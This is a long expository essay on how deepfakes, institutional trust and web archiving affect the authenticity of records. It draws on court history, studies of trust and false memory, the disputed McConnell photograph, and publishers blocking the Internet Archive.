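Courts have tried several ways to deal with people who might lie. In the eleventh century, an accused person might have to carry a hot iron for nine paces. If the burns were infected three days later, the court concluded that the person had lied. The Church withdrew its support for such ordeals in 1215, and juries took over. For centuries afterwards, English courts preferred documents and refused to hear many witnesses they thought likely to lie, including the parties to a case, their spouses, convicted criminals and atheists. Legislatures in Britain and America began to abolish these rules in the 1840s.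 Juries now hear almost everyone, and each side's lawyers cross-examine the other side's witnesses.

Photographs fitted into this system once courts began to treat them like paintings. In 1881 New York's Court of Appeals reasoned that a photograph, like a portrait, could help a jury if other testimony confirmed that it was accurate. American courts still use two versions of this approach:

- Under the "pictorial testimony" approach, a witness says that a picture fairly shows what the witness is describing. In theory the testimony is the evidence, and the picture only illustrates it.
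- Under the "silent witness" approach, someone who knows the recording system explains why its output is reliable. For example, the person who maintains a bank's cameras might explain how they work. The recording then counts as evidence in its own right.

Either way, a person vouches for the recording and the other side can question that person. In the model, cross-examination raises the chance of exposing a lie, and the penalty for perjury raises the liar's loss if exposed.

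Diamantis and colleagues expect courts to deal with deepfakes in much the same way, by tying recordings more closely to testimony and giving jurors more context. They think small changes to procedure may help, but they expect the biggest change to come from jurors learning to judge recordings more carefully. This reverses the relationship Rini describes, because testimony would now support recordings.

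According to Tech Policy Press' *The Ongoing Fight to Keep Evidence Intact*, attempts to benefit from the liar's dividend in court have so far been unsuccessful, which is an encouraging early sign.

However, the long history of trials does not show that juries usually reach the truth. Courts have to reach a verdict even when the evidence is poor, and they kept operating through centuries of trial by ordeal, which proved nothing. Diamantis and colleagues accept that cross-examination often fails, but they argue that it gives jurors something better to go on than a witness's manner or the look of a video.

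The method also suits recent events better than old ones, because nobody can cross-examine a photographer who died in 1950. An archivist can testify about how a print reached the archive and who has held it since, but Drewe's forgeries would have passed that test because they were in the Tate's files.

### Unknown witnesses

Rini worries in a footnote that if people judge recordings by their source, they may believe powerful institutions and ignore everyone else. Before recordings, members of marginalised groups often found that nobody believed them. Smartphone videos of police violence against Black Americans have forced the public to take seriously what it had dismissed as testimony. The reporter who accused Fukuda was also challenging a much more powerful person, and her recording mattered because people did not have to take her word for it.

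Judging evidence by its source can go badly wrong. Courts once refused to hear atheists and convicted criminals, and so threw out true testimony along with false. Established institutions have misrepresented people too. Habgood-Coote notes that manufacturers calibrated photographic film for white skin until the 1980s, so photographs often hid darker faces in shadow. Habgood-Coote criticises responses to deepfakes that defend established journalism without asking what is wrong with it.

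An unknown witness can gain credibility if a newspaper checks their video, publishes it and puts its own reputation behind it. But the witness needs an editor willing to listen, and in 1930 many American editors would not have listened to a Black witness to a police beating.

Videos from several strangers can also corroborate one another. If three unconnected people film the same arrest from different corners, their videos are strong evidence even if none of them has a reputation, as long as nobody could have fabricated all three. So an investigator now has to check that the witnesses are real and independent.

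Cryptographic timestamps work the same way for everyone, from a teenager to a broadcaster. A teenager who timestamps a phone video within a minute of an arrest can later show that nobody forged it afterwards to fit what other evidence had revealed.

These replies reduce the problem but do not remove it. An unknown person with a single video loses the most from deepfakes, and will often be the only source for something an institution wants to hide.

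### Who checks the institutions?

Another objection is that the reputation argument is circular. It depends on institutions being caught when they lie, but people have often used recordings to catch them. If recordings are only as trustworthy as the institutions that vouch for them, people can no longer use them to check those institutions independently.

Suppose, in the model, that a government department has a 3 per cent chance of being exposed if it lies about a meeting, 2 percentage points of which come from the possibility that someone recorded it. If lying gains the department 1 and exposure loses it 50, the expected loss is 1.5, so it does better to tell the truth. If people stop believing recordings, the chance of exposure falls to 1 per cent and the expected loss to 0.5, so it does better to lie. The department's reputation would then be weaker evidence, even though the department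 itself had not changed.

Habgood-Coote answers that people may compare many fallible sources with one another, and may never have relied on recordings as a foundation. A newspaper can check a minister's account against a civil servant's, and a rival newspaper can check them both. If people do work this way, recordings could become just another kind of testimony without the whole system failing. But Habgood-Coote acknowledges that, on Rini's view, anyone who ranks videos by their source has already conceded that deepfakes changed what videos are.

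Historians have established a great deal about the eighteenth century without recordings, which supports Habgood-Coote's main point. Rini accepts that testimony had workable norms before recordings existed but doubts that people could easily return to them. Nobody alive in a rich country has lived without recordings, and people might become too gullible or too suspicious without them. The old norms might also fail in a world of instant global communication.

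The objection is much weaker when the dispute is about what somebody published. If a newspaper rewrites a 1994 article, a reader can expose the change with a library's microfilm, even if nobody trusts video anymore. Reputation therefore protects existing publications better than it protects new claims about events that few people saw.

### Readers who distrust the institution

Some readers will not believe an institution, whatever its record. Tech Policy Press' *In Post-Authenticity AI Age, Knowledge Institutions Matter More Than Ever* argues that a certificate of authenticity is meaningless to people who distrust its issuer. It adds that the institutions people need for this purpose are in decline.

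One reason is that readers don't have to trust any single institution. If a government and an opposition newspaper both report that a minister resigned on 4 May, a reader who distrusts both can still believe the date, because the two are unlikely to have agreed on a lie. Lawyers use the same principle in court, where an admission from the opposing side is more convincing than praise from a friend. A reader can also check a document by computing its hash or comparing copies from two libraries, without trusting either library very much.

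These answers don't help someone who thinks all the institutions are working together, and they don't help with the many records that only one institution holds.

Distrust can also make an institution less trustworthy. Suppose a newspaper gains 1 unit from a lie and loses 50 if the lie is exposed, so lying benefits it only when the chance of exposure is below 2 per cent. If half of its readers decide that it always lies, it has already lost their trust, and exposure might lose it only 25. Lying would then benefit it whenever the chance of exposure is below 4 per cent. The loss is smaller still if the remaining readers are loyal partisans who would forgive a lie that helped their side.

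## Do people believe trusted sources when records are disputed?

The reputation argument assumes that people who doubt a record will turn to a source they trust and accept what it says. Researchers have tested parts of this assumption, mostly with current news rather than old records.

### A picture quiz for newspaper readers

Between 25 February and 9 March 2025, the Süddeutsche Zeitung, a respected Munich newspaper with about 285,000 online subscribers, invited readers to take a short quiz about pictures. *GenAI Misinformation, Trust, and News Consumption* (Campante, Durante and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment run through the quiz with 17,199 people, 94 per cent of them subscribers. One of the four researchers, Felix Hagemeister, works for the newspaper.

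Readers got one of two quizzes at random. In the AI quiz, they looked at three pairs of pictures and said whether the left picture, the right picture, both or neither was AI-generated. In the comparison quiz, all the pictures were genuine, and readers said which countries the pictures came from. Both groups spent about four minutes looking at news pictures, but only the AI quiz reminded readers how hard fakes are to spot.

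Readers answered 28 per cent of the AI quiz questions correctly, compared with the 25 per cent expected from random guessing, and more than a third got all three wrong. Afterwards they were more worried about disinformation than the comparison group, by about 0.2 points on a scale from 0 to 6. They also reported slightly less trust in every listed news outlet and platform, including the Süddeutsche Zeitung. Trust in the newspaper fell only from about 2.91 to 2.89 on a scale with a maximum of 3.

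Yet in the three days after the quiz, the same readers' daily visits to the newspaper's pages rose by about 2.5 per cent relative to the comparison group. The effect shrank over the following weeks and was no longer distinguishable from zero by the third. Heavy readers accounted for the increase, while people who seldom visited the site did not visit more often.

The effect on subscriptions lasted longer. Campante and colleagues followed 6,158 readers for five months, during which about 4.1 per cent of the comparison group and 2.9 per cent of the AI group cancelled. That is nearly a third fewer cancellations, although it amounts to fewer than 40 people. With numbers this small, the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from 0.3 to 2.1 percentage points.

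### Less trust, more use

Campante and colleagues explain this result with a model in which readers choose between sources of varying accuracy. AI fakes make every source less accurate, but a careful newspaper can filter out some of the fakes.

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a newspaper has an error level of 1 and a social media feed has 4, so the feed is four times as unreliable. If fakes add 4 to both, the levels become 5 and 8, and the newspaper loses most of its advantage because the feed is now only 1.6 times as unreliable. But if the newspaper filters out nine-tenths of the fakes, its level rises only to 1.4, and the feed is 5.7 times as unreliable. Readers then have reason to rely on the newspaper more than before, even while trusting it a little less. In this example, the newspaper increases its advantage only if it filters out more than three-quarters of the fakes.

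Real newspapers may not manage that. SalamPix's pictures reached publications including the Süddeutsche Zeitung, and the quiz took place a year before that affair.

The experiment is some evidence against the fear, which Rini shares, that people who learn about fakes will stop believing anything. These readers kept trusting the newspaper. But they trusted it almost completely to begin with, so their behaviour is weak evidence of how people who distrust it would react.

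The study also provides little evidence about disputed records of the past, because the researchers measured visits and cancellations, and nobody had to decide whether a particular record was genuine. A reader might renew a newspaper subscription and still not believe the paper when it reports that a moving photograph of a concentration camp is fake.

The effects on attitudes may not last either. In February 2026 the researchers surveyed a different sample of 1,683 people and found no effect on concern or trust. Nearly everyone in that sample gave the newspaper the highest possible trust rating, so trust had little room to rise, though it could have fallen.

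### What surveys show about trust

Most people trust the news far less than these subscribers do. In September 2026 the polling company Gallup found that 33 per cent of Americans had a great deal or a fair amount of trust in the mass media (Fischer, 2026, *Republicans' trust in media makes sharp comeback*). The share was up from a record low of 28 per cent a year earlier, but well below the 55 per cent of the late 1990s.

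Most of the rise came from Republicans, whose trust went from 8 to 22 per cent in a year, while Democrats' slipped from 51 to 50. The accuracy of American news outlets is very unlikely to have changed that much in a year, so the question probably measures political feeling as well as judgements of reliability. The question also covers the media as a whole, so someone who answers "not very much" may still believe a newspaper's report of who won an election in 1994.

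Other institutions are not an obvious substitute. *Confidence in U.S. Institutions Remains Near All-Time Low* (Saad, 2026) reported in July that Americans' average confidence in national institutions had been below 30 per cent for five years in a row.

In its 2025 survey, the Reuters Institute, a journalism research centre at Oxford, asked people where they would go to check something in the news that they suspected was false. According to the institute's *Digital News Report 2025. Episode 4*, 38 per cent chose a news source they trusted, 35 per cent an official source such as a government website, and 33 per cent a search engine. Press Gazette reports that 14 per cent chose social media and 9 per cent an AI chatbot. People could choose more than one answer, and a search engine only leads to some other source.

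More people chose trusted news sources than any other option, but most did not choose them. The Reuters Institute found that people with less education were much less likely to name news media, official sources, search engines or fact-checkers, and more likely to say they didn't know where to go. Political groups differed more in their willingness to rely on some sources than in which sources they preferred. For many people, the problem may be that they have no source they would check, rather than that they trust the wrong one.

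These answers are what people say they would do. In practice they may check less often, because checking takes effort and someone scrolling past an old photograph may not suspect that it needs checking.

### False denials of text and video

Disputes over a record often begin when the person it embarrasses denies that it is genuine. In the liar's dividend experiments by Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, false denials helped politicians when the evidence was text but did little when it was video. The politicians either stressed how hard it is to know what is true when there is so much misinformation, or called on supporters to rally against opponents they accused of spreading lies.

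Both worked against written reports, even among people outside the politician's own party. Neither reduced people's general trust in the media.

The result for text counts against the reputation argument. People who read about a scandal, unlike those who watch a video of it, can't see what the politician did and have only the news outlet's word for it. When the politician denied the scandal, some participants believed the denial, or at least gave the politician the benefit of the doubt, even though the scandal was real.

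If people start to judge video by its source, as the reputation argument recommends, they may become as receptive to false denials of video as they already are to false denials of text. The experiments are too old to show whether this has happened, and they measured support for politicians in the news, who have partisans ready to defend them. A denial about a long-dead official might matter less to most readers, though Holocaust deniers show that some people have strong motives to reject old records.

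### Mitch McConnell's newspaper

In July 2026 many people refused to believe a photograph that was almost certainly genuine. Mitch McConnell, a Republican senator from Kentucky, had been out of public view for weeks after a fall and was rumoured to be in critical condition. On 7 July an account on X posted a different picture, which showed him on life support. Payne (2026), in *FAKE Photo Of Mitch McConnell On Life Support Was Generated Using OpenAI*, reports that a watermark showed it was made with OpenAI's tools.

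Five days later McConnell's office released a real photograph. It shows him holding a newspaper, propped up on pillows beside his wife, Elaine Chao. Some people on X called it AI-generated, and others said it dated from a hospital stay in 2023. X's chatbot, Grok, told users it was "the exact same one" from April 2023 (McCullough, 2026, *Social media users spread conspiracy theories about Mitch McConnell after photo release*). A fellow Republican senator, Ron Johnson, said a source had told him the photograph might be old (Hindustan Times, 2026, *Mitch McConnell update*).

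One post seemed to prove that the photograph was fake by showing a close-up of the newspaper with sharp but meaningless text, a common fault in AI images. Thompson (2026), in *FAKE Garbled Newspaper Text Does NOT Appear*, enlarged the same corner of the released photograph and got only a blur. That copy was 713 by 660 pixels, too small to contain readable newsprint. Somebody had apparently used AI to "enhance" the corner, and the software had invented the text. It had also turned a baseball player's gold chains into grime on his neck, and the Texas A&M logo on his helmet into a garbled New York Yankees one. The person who posted the close-up may have believed it was genuine.

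Fact-checkers examined the photograph in several ways:

- Two forensic specialists, Matthew Stamm and Hany Farid, found no sign of AI generation.
- Google's and OpenAI's tools for recognising their own images found nothing.
- A reverse image search found no earlier copy, according to Payne (2026), in *Mitch McConnell Photo Released In July 2026 Has NOT Been Publicly Available*.
- The layout of the blurry page matched the sports section of that day's Washington Post.

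Each of the first three checks has a weakness. Detectors miss many fakes, not every generator adds a watermark, and an old photograph could have stayed private until July. The newspaper was the best evidence against the 2023 theory. The picture of the baseball player dates from March 2026, and the Post published the page on 12 July. A photograph that contains the page therefore cannot be from 2023 unless somebody pasted it in, and the forensic specialists found no sign of that.

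The newspaper therefore gave the earliest possible date, and the release on 12 July gave the latest. Anyone could check the match without trusting McConnell's office, because the Post had published the page.

McConnell's office was also the only source of the photograph, and it had an obvious interest in showing that he was recovering. Stamm advised doubters to look for other photographs, but there weren't any. In 2024, people had similarly called an Associated Press photograph of Donald Trump fake because an altered copy gave him six fingers, as PolitiFact explains. That photographer had taken many other pictures at the same rally, so doubters could compare them.

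Nobody measured how many people believed the claims about McConnell or changed their minds after fact-checkers responded. But the case shows how a fake close-up can turn careful readers against a genuine record, because it seems to show the kind of error they look for when they zoom in to check the evidence.

### Memories of things that did not happen

A fake can also change what people remember, even if every archive still has the correct record. In *Changing History*, Sacchi, Agnoli and Loftus (2007) showed 299 Italians aged 19 to 84 either genuine or doctored photographs of two protests.

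Researchers added crowds along both sides of the road to the famous 1989 picture of a man standing in front of tanks in Beijing. They also added riot police and a masked demonstrator to a picture of a largely peaceful march in Rome in 2003 against the Iraq war. People who saw the altered Beijing picture gave higher estimates of how many had taken part. Those who saw the altered Rome picture remembered more violence, damage and injuries, and said they were less inclined to join a protest in future.

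Some of these answers may not reflect changed memories. Someone who barely remembers the Beijing protest and sees a crowd in the photograph has good reason to raise their estimate of its size. They have learned something false from a picture that researchers presented as real. That is also harmful, but it is an ordinary case of trusting false evidence.

A larger experiment, reported in *False Memories of Fabricated Political Events* (2013), tested memories of events that never happened. Frenda and colleagues asked 5,269 people about three real political events and one invented one, each with a photograph. One of the fakes showed Barack Obama shaking hands with the president of Iran. About half said they remembered the invented event, and 27 per cent said they had seen it on the news. Conservatives were more likely to remember the handshake, while liberals were more likely to remember an invented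 story of George W. Bush on holiday during Hurricane Katrina.

Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic Human Memories*, tested what AI editing does to the memory of pictures people have just seen. The 200 participants first looked at a set of original photographs and then did an unrelated task. Next, each of four groups of 50 saw a different version:

1. the same photographs again,
2. photographs that AI had edited,
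3. AI-generated videos based on the original photographs, or
4. AI-generated videos based on the edited photographs.

Finally, everyone answered questions about the original photographs, which they had all seen earlier in the same session. The group that saw videos of edited photographs had 2.05 times as many false memories as the group that saw the originals again, and was 1.19 times as confident in them.

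The doubling was relative to people who saw the correct pictures twice, so it does not show that AI video misleads people more than other methods do. *Face/Off* (Murphy and colleagues, 2023) compared deepfakes with text. The researchers told 436 people about film remakes that don't exist, some with deepfake clips and some with only a written description. On average, 49 per cent said they remembered a remake, but the deepfakes were no more effective than the text. AI may therefore have more effect on how many false versions people see than on how convincing each one is.

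False memories make witness testimony harder for historians to use. Suppose someone who marched in Rome in 2003 sees the doctored picture online, and twenty years later sincerely tells an interviewer about the riot police. The testimony seems to confirm the picture. But because the picture produced the testimony, the two aren't independent, and a historian who multiplies their likelihood ratios will be far too confident. An interview recorded before the fake appeared doesn't have this problem, which is one reason to collect and date testimony early.

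The original photograph from Rome would still expose the fake, but someone who already remembers the riot police has no reason to look for it.

### Do warnings undo the damage?

Warning labels from fact-checkers reduce belief in false headlines, even among people who distrust fact-checkers. *Fact-checker Warning Labels Are Effective Even for Those Who Distrust Fact-checkers* (Martel and Rand, 2024) combined 21 experiments in which 14,133 participants judged true and false news posts with or without labels. Labels lowered belief in false headlines by 27.6 per cent on average, and by 12.9 per cent among the people who trusted fact-checkers least. If 40 in 100 readers would otherwise believe a false headline, a label would reduce that to about 29, or to about 35 among the most distrustful readers.

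This is some of the best evidence that a source's verdict can influence people who don't much like the source. But most of those who would have believed the headline still did. The participants judged headlines in a survey, where they were likely to notice the labels.

A deepfake video may still influence people who have been warned that it is fake. Clark and Lewandowsky (2026), in *The Continued Influence of AI-generated Deepfake Videos Despite Transparency Warnings*, ran three experiments with a couple of hundred people each. Participants watched a deepfake of someone confessing to a crime or other wrongdoing, and some first received a warning that the video was fake. The warning helped, but many people still relied on the confession when judging the person's guilt, including some who said they believed the warning.

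The two results are compatible. Martel and Rand measured whether people believed a claim, while Clark and Lewandowsky also measured whether a video influenced people who knew it was fake. A reader could correctly say that a photograph of grateful camp prisoners is AI-generated and still picture the liberation that way. Neither study tested whether a label's effect lasts for years, which matters most for beliefs about the past.

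Labels can also affect trust in genuine material. In *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?*, Prajod and Cools (2026) studied how 40 people reacted to news articles with no notice about AI use, a one-line notice or a detailed one. Not every notice lowered trust, but they found a trade-off between readers' wish for openness and their trust in the article. The study is small and did not involve fakes. Still, some readers may trust a scan less if an archive discloses that it used AI to sharpen it, and a forger who discloses nothing would avoid that loss of trust.

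A missing label can mislead people too. Pennycook and colleagues (2020), in *The Implied Truth Effect*, found that when some false headlines carried warnings, people became more likely to believe the false headlines without one. More than half of the fake camp posts in the Hamburg collection had no label. A reader who has seen Meta label other posts could reasonably assume these were real.

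## What if the trusted institution changes or withholds the record?

Corrections and labels are only as reliable as the institution that issues them. The changes at TUAW and archive.today were discovered because other people had kept copies. Many news publishers now try to stop the largest web archive from making such copies, and the US government has removed large numbers of its own web pages since January 2025.

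### Newspapers that block the Wayback Machine

The New York Times began blocking the Internet Archive's crawlers in late 2025. According to MediaPost, a Times spokesperson objected that the Wayback Machine gives AI companies and others "unfettered access to Times content" without permission. The newspaper is suing OpenAI and Microsoft for training models on its articles without payment, and a free copy elsewhere would make any licence it hopes to sell less valuable.

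In January 2026, the journalism site Nieman Lab found 241 news sites in nine countries that disallowed at least one of the Internet Archive's crawlers, according to The Next Web's *News publishers are blocking the Internet Archive’s Wayback Machine*. By May, Deck and Tameez (2026) had listed 382 sites, including more than 340 local ones in the United States, in *More than 340 local news outlets are limiting the Internet Archive’s access*. They checked each site's robots.txt, a public file in which the owner asks particular crawlers to stay away.

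The two counts are not strictly comparable. In May, Deck and Tameez also looked for Heritrix, a crawler they had since confirmed belonged to the Archive, and checked some sites that were not in their original database. Some of the 141 additional sites may therefore have been blocking the Archive all along. Other blocks may have no effect. WIRED's *The Internet's Most Powerful Archiving Tool Is in Peril* (2026) cites a count of 23 major news sites that block "ia_archiverbot", but Mark Graham, the Wayback Machine's director, told Deck and Tameez that it doesn't use a crawler of that name.

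A few companies are responsible for most of these blocks. About four-fifths of the sites in the January count belonged to USA Today Co., and many on the May list belong to it or to four other large chains. DW considers the blocks more dangerous to the Archive than the e-book lawsuit it lost, because they result from many separate business decisions that no court ruling can undo.

### Is the fear of scraping justified?

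The Internet Archive goes too far in calling the concern that AI companies take news articles from the Wayback Machine unfounded. No news publisher has confirmed to Nieman Lab that this happened to its articles, but Reddit said it had caught AI companies collecting its posts this way, and then restricted the Archive to saving only Reddit's home page (Willison, 2025, *Reddit will block the Internet Archive*). In September 2026 the Internet Archive itself reported waves of high-volume automated traffic, although it did not say who was behind them.

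Graham replies to the publishers in Techdirt's *Preserving The Web Is Not The Problem. Losing It Is* (2026) that the Wayback Machine limits how fast anyone can download pages, and that its staff watch for new forms of scraping. These defences sometimes lock out human readers by mistake, which makes it harder for people to check a record.

*Blocking The Internet Archive Won't Stop AI* (2026), which Techdirt reprinted from the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, compares the blocks to a newspaper forbidding libraries to keep copies. The comparison is fair for historians but less exact commercially, because a library that bought one printed copy could not show it to the whole world at once.

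The Guardian has tried something in between. According to WIRED, it lets the crawler in but keeps its articles out of the Wayback Machine's public pages and the interface that other programs use. The newspaper's head of licensing, Robert Hahn, was mainly worried about that interface and called the Wayback Machine itself "less risky", as Pixel Envy's *Publishers Are Restricting Internet Archive, Access Attempting to Avoid A.I. Scraping* reports. An independent copy can still exist, though ordinary readers can't see it today. If other publishers accepted closed copies, which the Archive would open after ten years or when a court asked, they could keep recent articles from AI companies, and historians would lose little.

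Publishers may soon get more control over crawlers. New York's legislature has passed the Stealth Crawler Prohibition Act, which would require anyone who runs a crawler on a news site to disclose their identity and purpose, and would let publishers seek court orders to identify anonymous crawlers. The Internet Archive has asked Governor Kathy Hochul to veto it, as have EFF and other civil society groups. The law firm Clark Hill expected no decision before the November election (*New York Ends Legislative Session Focused on Surveillance Pricing and Website Crawlers*, 2026).

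The bill matters for anyone who looks for stealth edits. A website can show a known crawler a different page from the one readers see, so a checker sometimes has good reason not to identify itself.

### What a block does to later checks

Blocking a web archive stops it from taking new snapshots but does not by itself delete old ones, so the effect depends on when an article appeared. Suppose a newspaper starts blocking archives in 2026 and quietly rewrites two articles in 2032, one from 2019 and one from 2028. Readers can still compare the 2019 article with an old snapshot. The 2028 article has no snapshot, so if the newspaper later restores the original wording, readers may be unable to prove that the rewritten version was ever online.

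The Archive's coverage was already thin. The Pew Research Center found in 2024 that 38 per cent of web pages from 2013 were no longer accessible, and the Archive's analysis suggests that the Wayback Machine has saved roughly 15 per cent of such pages. Of every 100 pages from 2013, about 6 survive only as snapshots and about 32 seem to be gone from both the live web and the Archive. Fight for the Future's *20,000+ Call on The Atlantic, New York Times, and USA Today* (2026) uses the same figures in its case against the blocks.

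Publishers can keep their own archives (Fortune, 2026), and some may have every version of every article. But these archives aren't independent of the publisher, so they add little to the risk of exposure that helps keep a newspaper honest.

Internal archives can also be incomplete. Graham recalls a senior researcher at the New York Times saying that staff use the Wayback Machine all the time, and that it has material they can't find in the newspaper's own archives. Smaller newsrooms are probably worse off. *Today's News for Tomorrow*, from the American association Investigative Reporters and Editors, cites a 2019 study in which most news outlets had not considered even basic strategies for preserving their digital content.

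### Pages removed from US government websites

New American administrations usually change federal websites, but the removals that began in January 2025, when Donald Trump returned to office, were much larger. Graham called their scope and pace unprecedented in Michigan Public's *As the Trump administration purges web pages* (2025). Documents on education, health and science were taken down, as was the entire website of USAID, the foreign aid agency. A congressional committee's timeline of the attack on the Capitol on 6 January 2021 has also disappeared from the committee's website.

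Librarians had prepared for changes of this kind. Since 2008, a group of institutions has copied federal websites around the end of each presidential term, according to the End of Term Web Archive's *Building the Collections*. They copy the sites before the election, around it, and before and after the inauguration. The 2024–25 collection contains petabytes (thousands of terabytes) of material, including two million videos. The University at Buffalo Libraries' guide *Government Information Data Rescue* lists tools for searching such collections, including one that covers more than 10 million government PDFs.

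Graham says the team always misses material that the collection should have included. After the main crawl, the State Department announced that it would remove social media posts from earlier administrations, including those of embassies. The team copied material from more than 700 accounts on X, but some posts disappeared before it could copy them. The team is now considering a freedom of information request to recover them.

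According to Newsjunkie, anyone can download the End of Term files, unlike most of the stored files behind the Wayback Machine. A university in another country can therefore keep its own copy of the collection and check the Internet Archive's copy against it.

In February 2025 a federal judge ordered health agencies to restore web pages that doctors relied on. The agencies put notices on some of the restored pages disowning their contents. A year later the CIA closed the World Factbook, its public reference work on the world's countries, and took the old editions offline too. Willison, a software developer, retrieved the 2020 edition from the Internet Archive and republished it. It was the last edition the CIA had offered as a single download, so the republished copy was more than five years out of date.

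An old copy is enough for a historian who wants to know what the government published in 2020. It is less useful to a doctor, who can't tell whether an archived guideline is still good advice, or to a scientist who needs this year's measurements. *Archiving projects protect the future by preserving the past* (Peet, 2025) describes the Data Rescue Project, which collects government data sets before officials can take them down. The project can't supply data that an agency has stopped gathering.

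An unannounced edit is harder to notice than a removal, because a missing page produces an error while a changed number in a table looks like any other number. Graham explains in the Newsjunkie interview that the web has no way to alert people to such changes, so somebody has to choose the right page and compare its snapshots.

The National Archives, which keeps federal records, is not independent of the government either, because it belongs to the executive branch. The Conversationalist's *On Guerrilla Archives in the Disinformation Age* (2026) notes that Trump fired the agency's head in 2025. The agency had earlier not received all the records of Trump's first term, although the law required their transfer. The article calls the End of Term collection a grassroots alternative.

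### An altered photograph from the White House

On 22 January 2026 federal agents arrested Nekima Levy Armstrong, a civil rights lawyer, over a protest at a church in St Paul, Minnesota. Kristi Noem, secretary of homeland security at the time, posted a photograph of the arrest in which Levy Armstrong looks composed. The White House then posted the same photograph, altered to show Levy Armstrong in tears.

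People could expose the alteration without a detector because both versions were public and the rest of the scene matched. The two copies came from different offices of the same government. If Noem had not posted the original, Levy Armstrong could still have denied crying, but it would have been her word against an official picture.

White House officials did not claim that the picture was genuine. Kaelan Dorr, a deputy communications director, answered criticism of it by saying that "the memes will continue". The threat of exposure is unlikely to deter a source that treats an altered picture as a joke and sees no need to apologise.

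People who saw both versions in January could perhaps treat the White House's post as a meme. A historian who finds only that post in 2070 will have a government record that is authentic, because it came from the White House's account, but shows something false. Neither good custody nor a timestamp would reveal the alteration.

### Who answers for a local paper's archive?

An institution can also lose the ability to vouch for its records without intending to deceive anyone. McClatchy, which publishes the Miami Herald and many other American newspapers, is among the chains limiting the Internet Archive's access, and it laid off staff in autumn 2026. Each layoff may remove someone who could notice or explain a change to an old article, though the layoffs are not evidence that anyone has changed or lost one.

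Suppose that in 2030 a reader complains that a paragraph about a sheriff has vanished from a 2017 article. Somebody has to find the earlier version, work out whether an editor removed the paragraph and why, and add a note. The reporter would probably remember the story, but if the reporter and the local editor have both left, the complaint may reach a technician at head office who can see only the current text. Concern for its reputation gives the company a reason to answer honestly, but it may no longer employ anyone who knows what happened to the paragraph.

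People who had worked on the articles, such as Christina Warren at TUAW, helped expose several of the earlier cases. A purchased or neglected archive becomes easier to falsify as these people move away or die.

Many website owners are indifferent to old work. Karl Bode, a technology journalist for several decades, writes in Techdirt's *340 Local News Outlets Now Blocking The Internet Archive* (2026) that site owners have deleted the vast majority of Bode's articles. AI may change this a little, because old articles are now worth money as training data, which gives a news chain a reason to keep them. But it doesn't give the chain a reason to let outsiders see them or to answer questions about a paragraph from 2017.

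Salon, one of the first magazines to publish only on the web, was better preserved. It announced in 2026 that it was closing after 31 years. The Internet Archive had been copying the site for nearly three decades, and more than 250,000 of its articles are available in the Wayback Machine, according to the Archive's *Preserving 30 Years of Salon Journalism*. If a newspaper blocks the Archive's crawlers from 2026 and closes in 2035, its last nine years may survive only on servers that a liquidator can switch off.

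The Internet Archive, IRE and the Poynter Institute, a journalism school, are training newsrooms to preserve their work. The first group had 33 outlets, and the organizers aim to reach 300 by the end of 2027. Participants get the Archive's paid preservation services for free (Poynter, 2025). This should help small newsrooms that want outside copies but lack the money or skill to make them. It will do less for a local editor whose parent company blocks the crawlers.

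### Checks that do not require trusting the keeper

According to Library Innovation Lab's *Local News as Public Data* (2026), many American editors two hundred years ago knew they were also writing for future readers. They could leave much of the preservation to others because every subscriber and library received a physical copy that the editor could not change. Much of today's news has never existed on paper, so older safeguards only partly apply to it.

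| Safeguard | What the keeper must do to defeat it | Does it cover born-digital material? |
|---|---|---|
| Legal deposit | Make the deposit libraries change or surrender their copies | Widely in the UK, only partly in the US |
| Copies abroad | Gain control of an institution in another country | Yes, if someone copied the material in time |
| Rival outlets | Make competitors change their own reports | Yes, if a rival covered the event |
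| Paper and microfilm | Find and replace every copy | No, unless someone printed it |

Legal deposit is a duty to give copies of published works to designated libraries. In Britain it has covered websites since 2013, so the deposit libraries can copy news sites without asking each publisher. Readers generally have to visit a library to see the copies, which protects publishers' sales and makes bulk scraping difficult. This is close to the closed archive suggested above. A cyberattack on the British Library in October 2023 exposed a serious weakness in this system by taking the UK Web Archive offline for more than a year.

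American law requires publishers to deposit printed works with the Library of Congress but has no comparable rule for ordinary websites. The library collects some sites anyway, including Joy Reid's blog, but not every local news site.

The United States has a separate system of depository libraries for government publications. The Internet Archive joined it in July 2025 and is now one of more than 1,100 members, according to Internet Archive's *Government Information Belongs to Everyone* (2026). To change a printed report, the government would have to deal with every library that holds it. It has some power to do so because the copies remain federal property. In October 2001, after the September 11 attacks, officials told depository libraries to destroy a CD-ROM about public water supplies. The order removed the copies, but officials could not keep it secret from so many librarians.

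This protection is weaker for digital publications if libraries only link to a file on a government server. Some American libraries therefore use LOCKSS to keep and compare their own copies of federal documents.

Copies abroad protect against a government that can put pressure on every institution at home, as the Soviet photographs showed. The Internet Archive is itself exposed to such pressure: Edwards (2026), who manages its infrastructure, lists 22,000 disks in data centres in the San Francisco Bay Area. A library in Alexandria, Egypt, received a copy of the web collection's first years in 2002, but that copy can't show what a newspaper published in 2026. LIMSWiki's *Internet Archive* reports that the Archive's European branch opened a new headquarters in September 2025. A European office adds protection only if it holds copies and can refuse an American order to change them.

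Coverage by rival outlets helps readers check what happened more than it helps them check an article's original wording. If two newspapers reported the same council vote and one later changes its account of the result, the two reports will conflict. The second report can't prove what the first newspaper originally printed, but a resident who wants to know how the council voted may not need that proof. A town with one surviving newspaper lacks this check, and two papers that printed the same agency story count as one source.

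Paper and microfilm are still the hardest records to rewrite in bulk. After the US Supreme Court ruled in 2001 that publishers needed freelancers' permission to sell their articles in electronic databases, the New York Times began removing tens of thousands of articles from such databases. The newspaper could not remove the same articles from the microfilm held in libraries.

Newspapers that still print can use this protection for only part of what they publish, because a printed edition omits online-only stories and all later updates. A library could print a selection of web pages, but forgers can print pages too, so a printout is only as trustworthy as whoever made it. For a born-digital photograph, the original camera file is the closest equivalent to a negative. If the photographer gives copies to the newspaper and a library, and one of them alters the picture, the other can show the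 difference.
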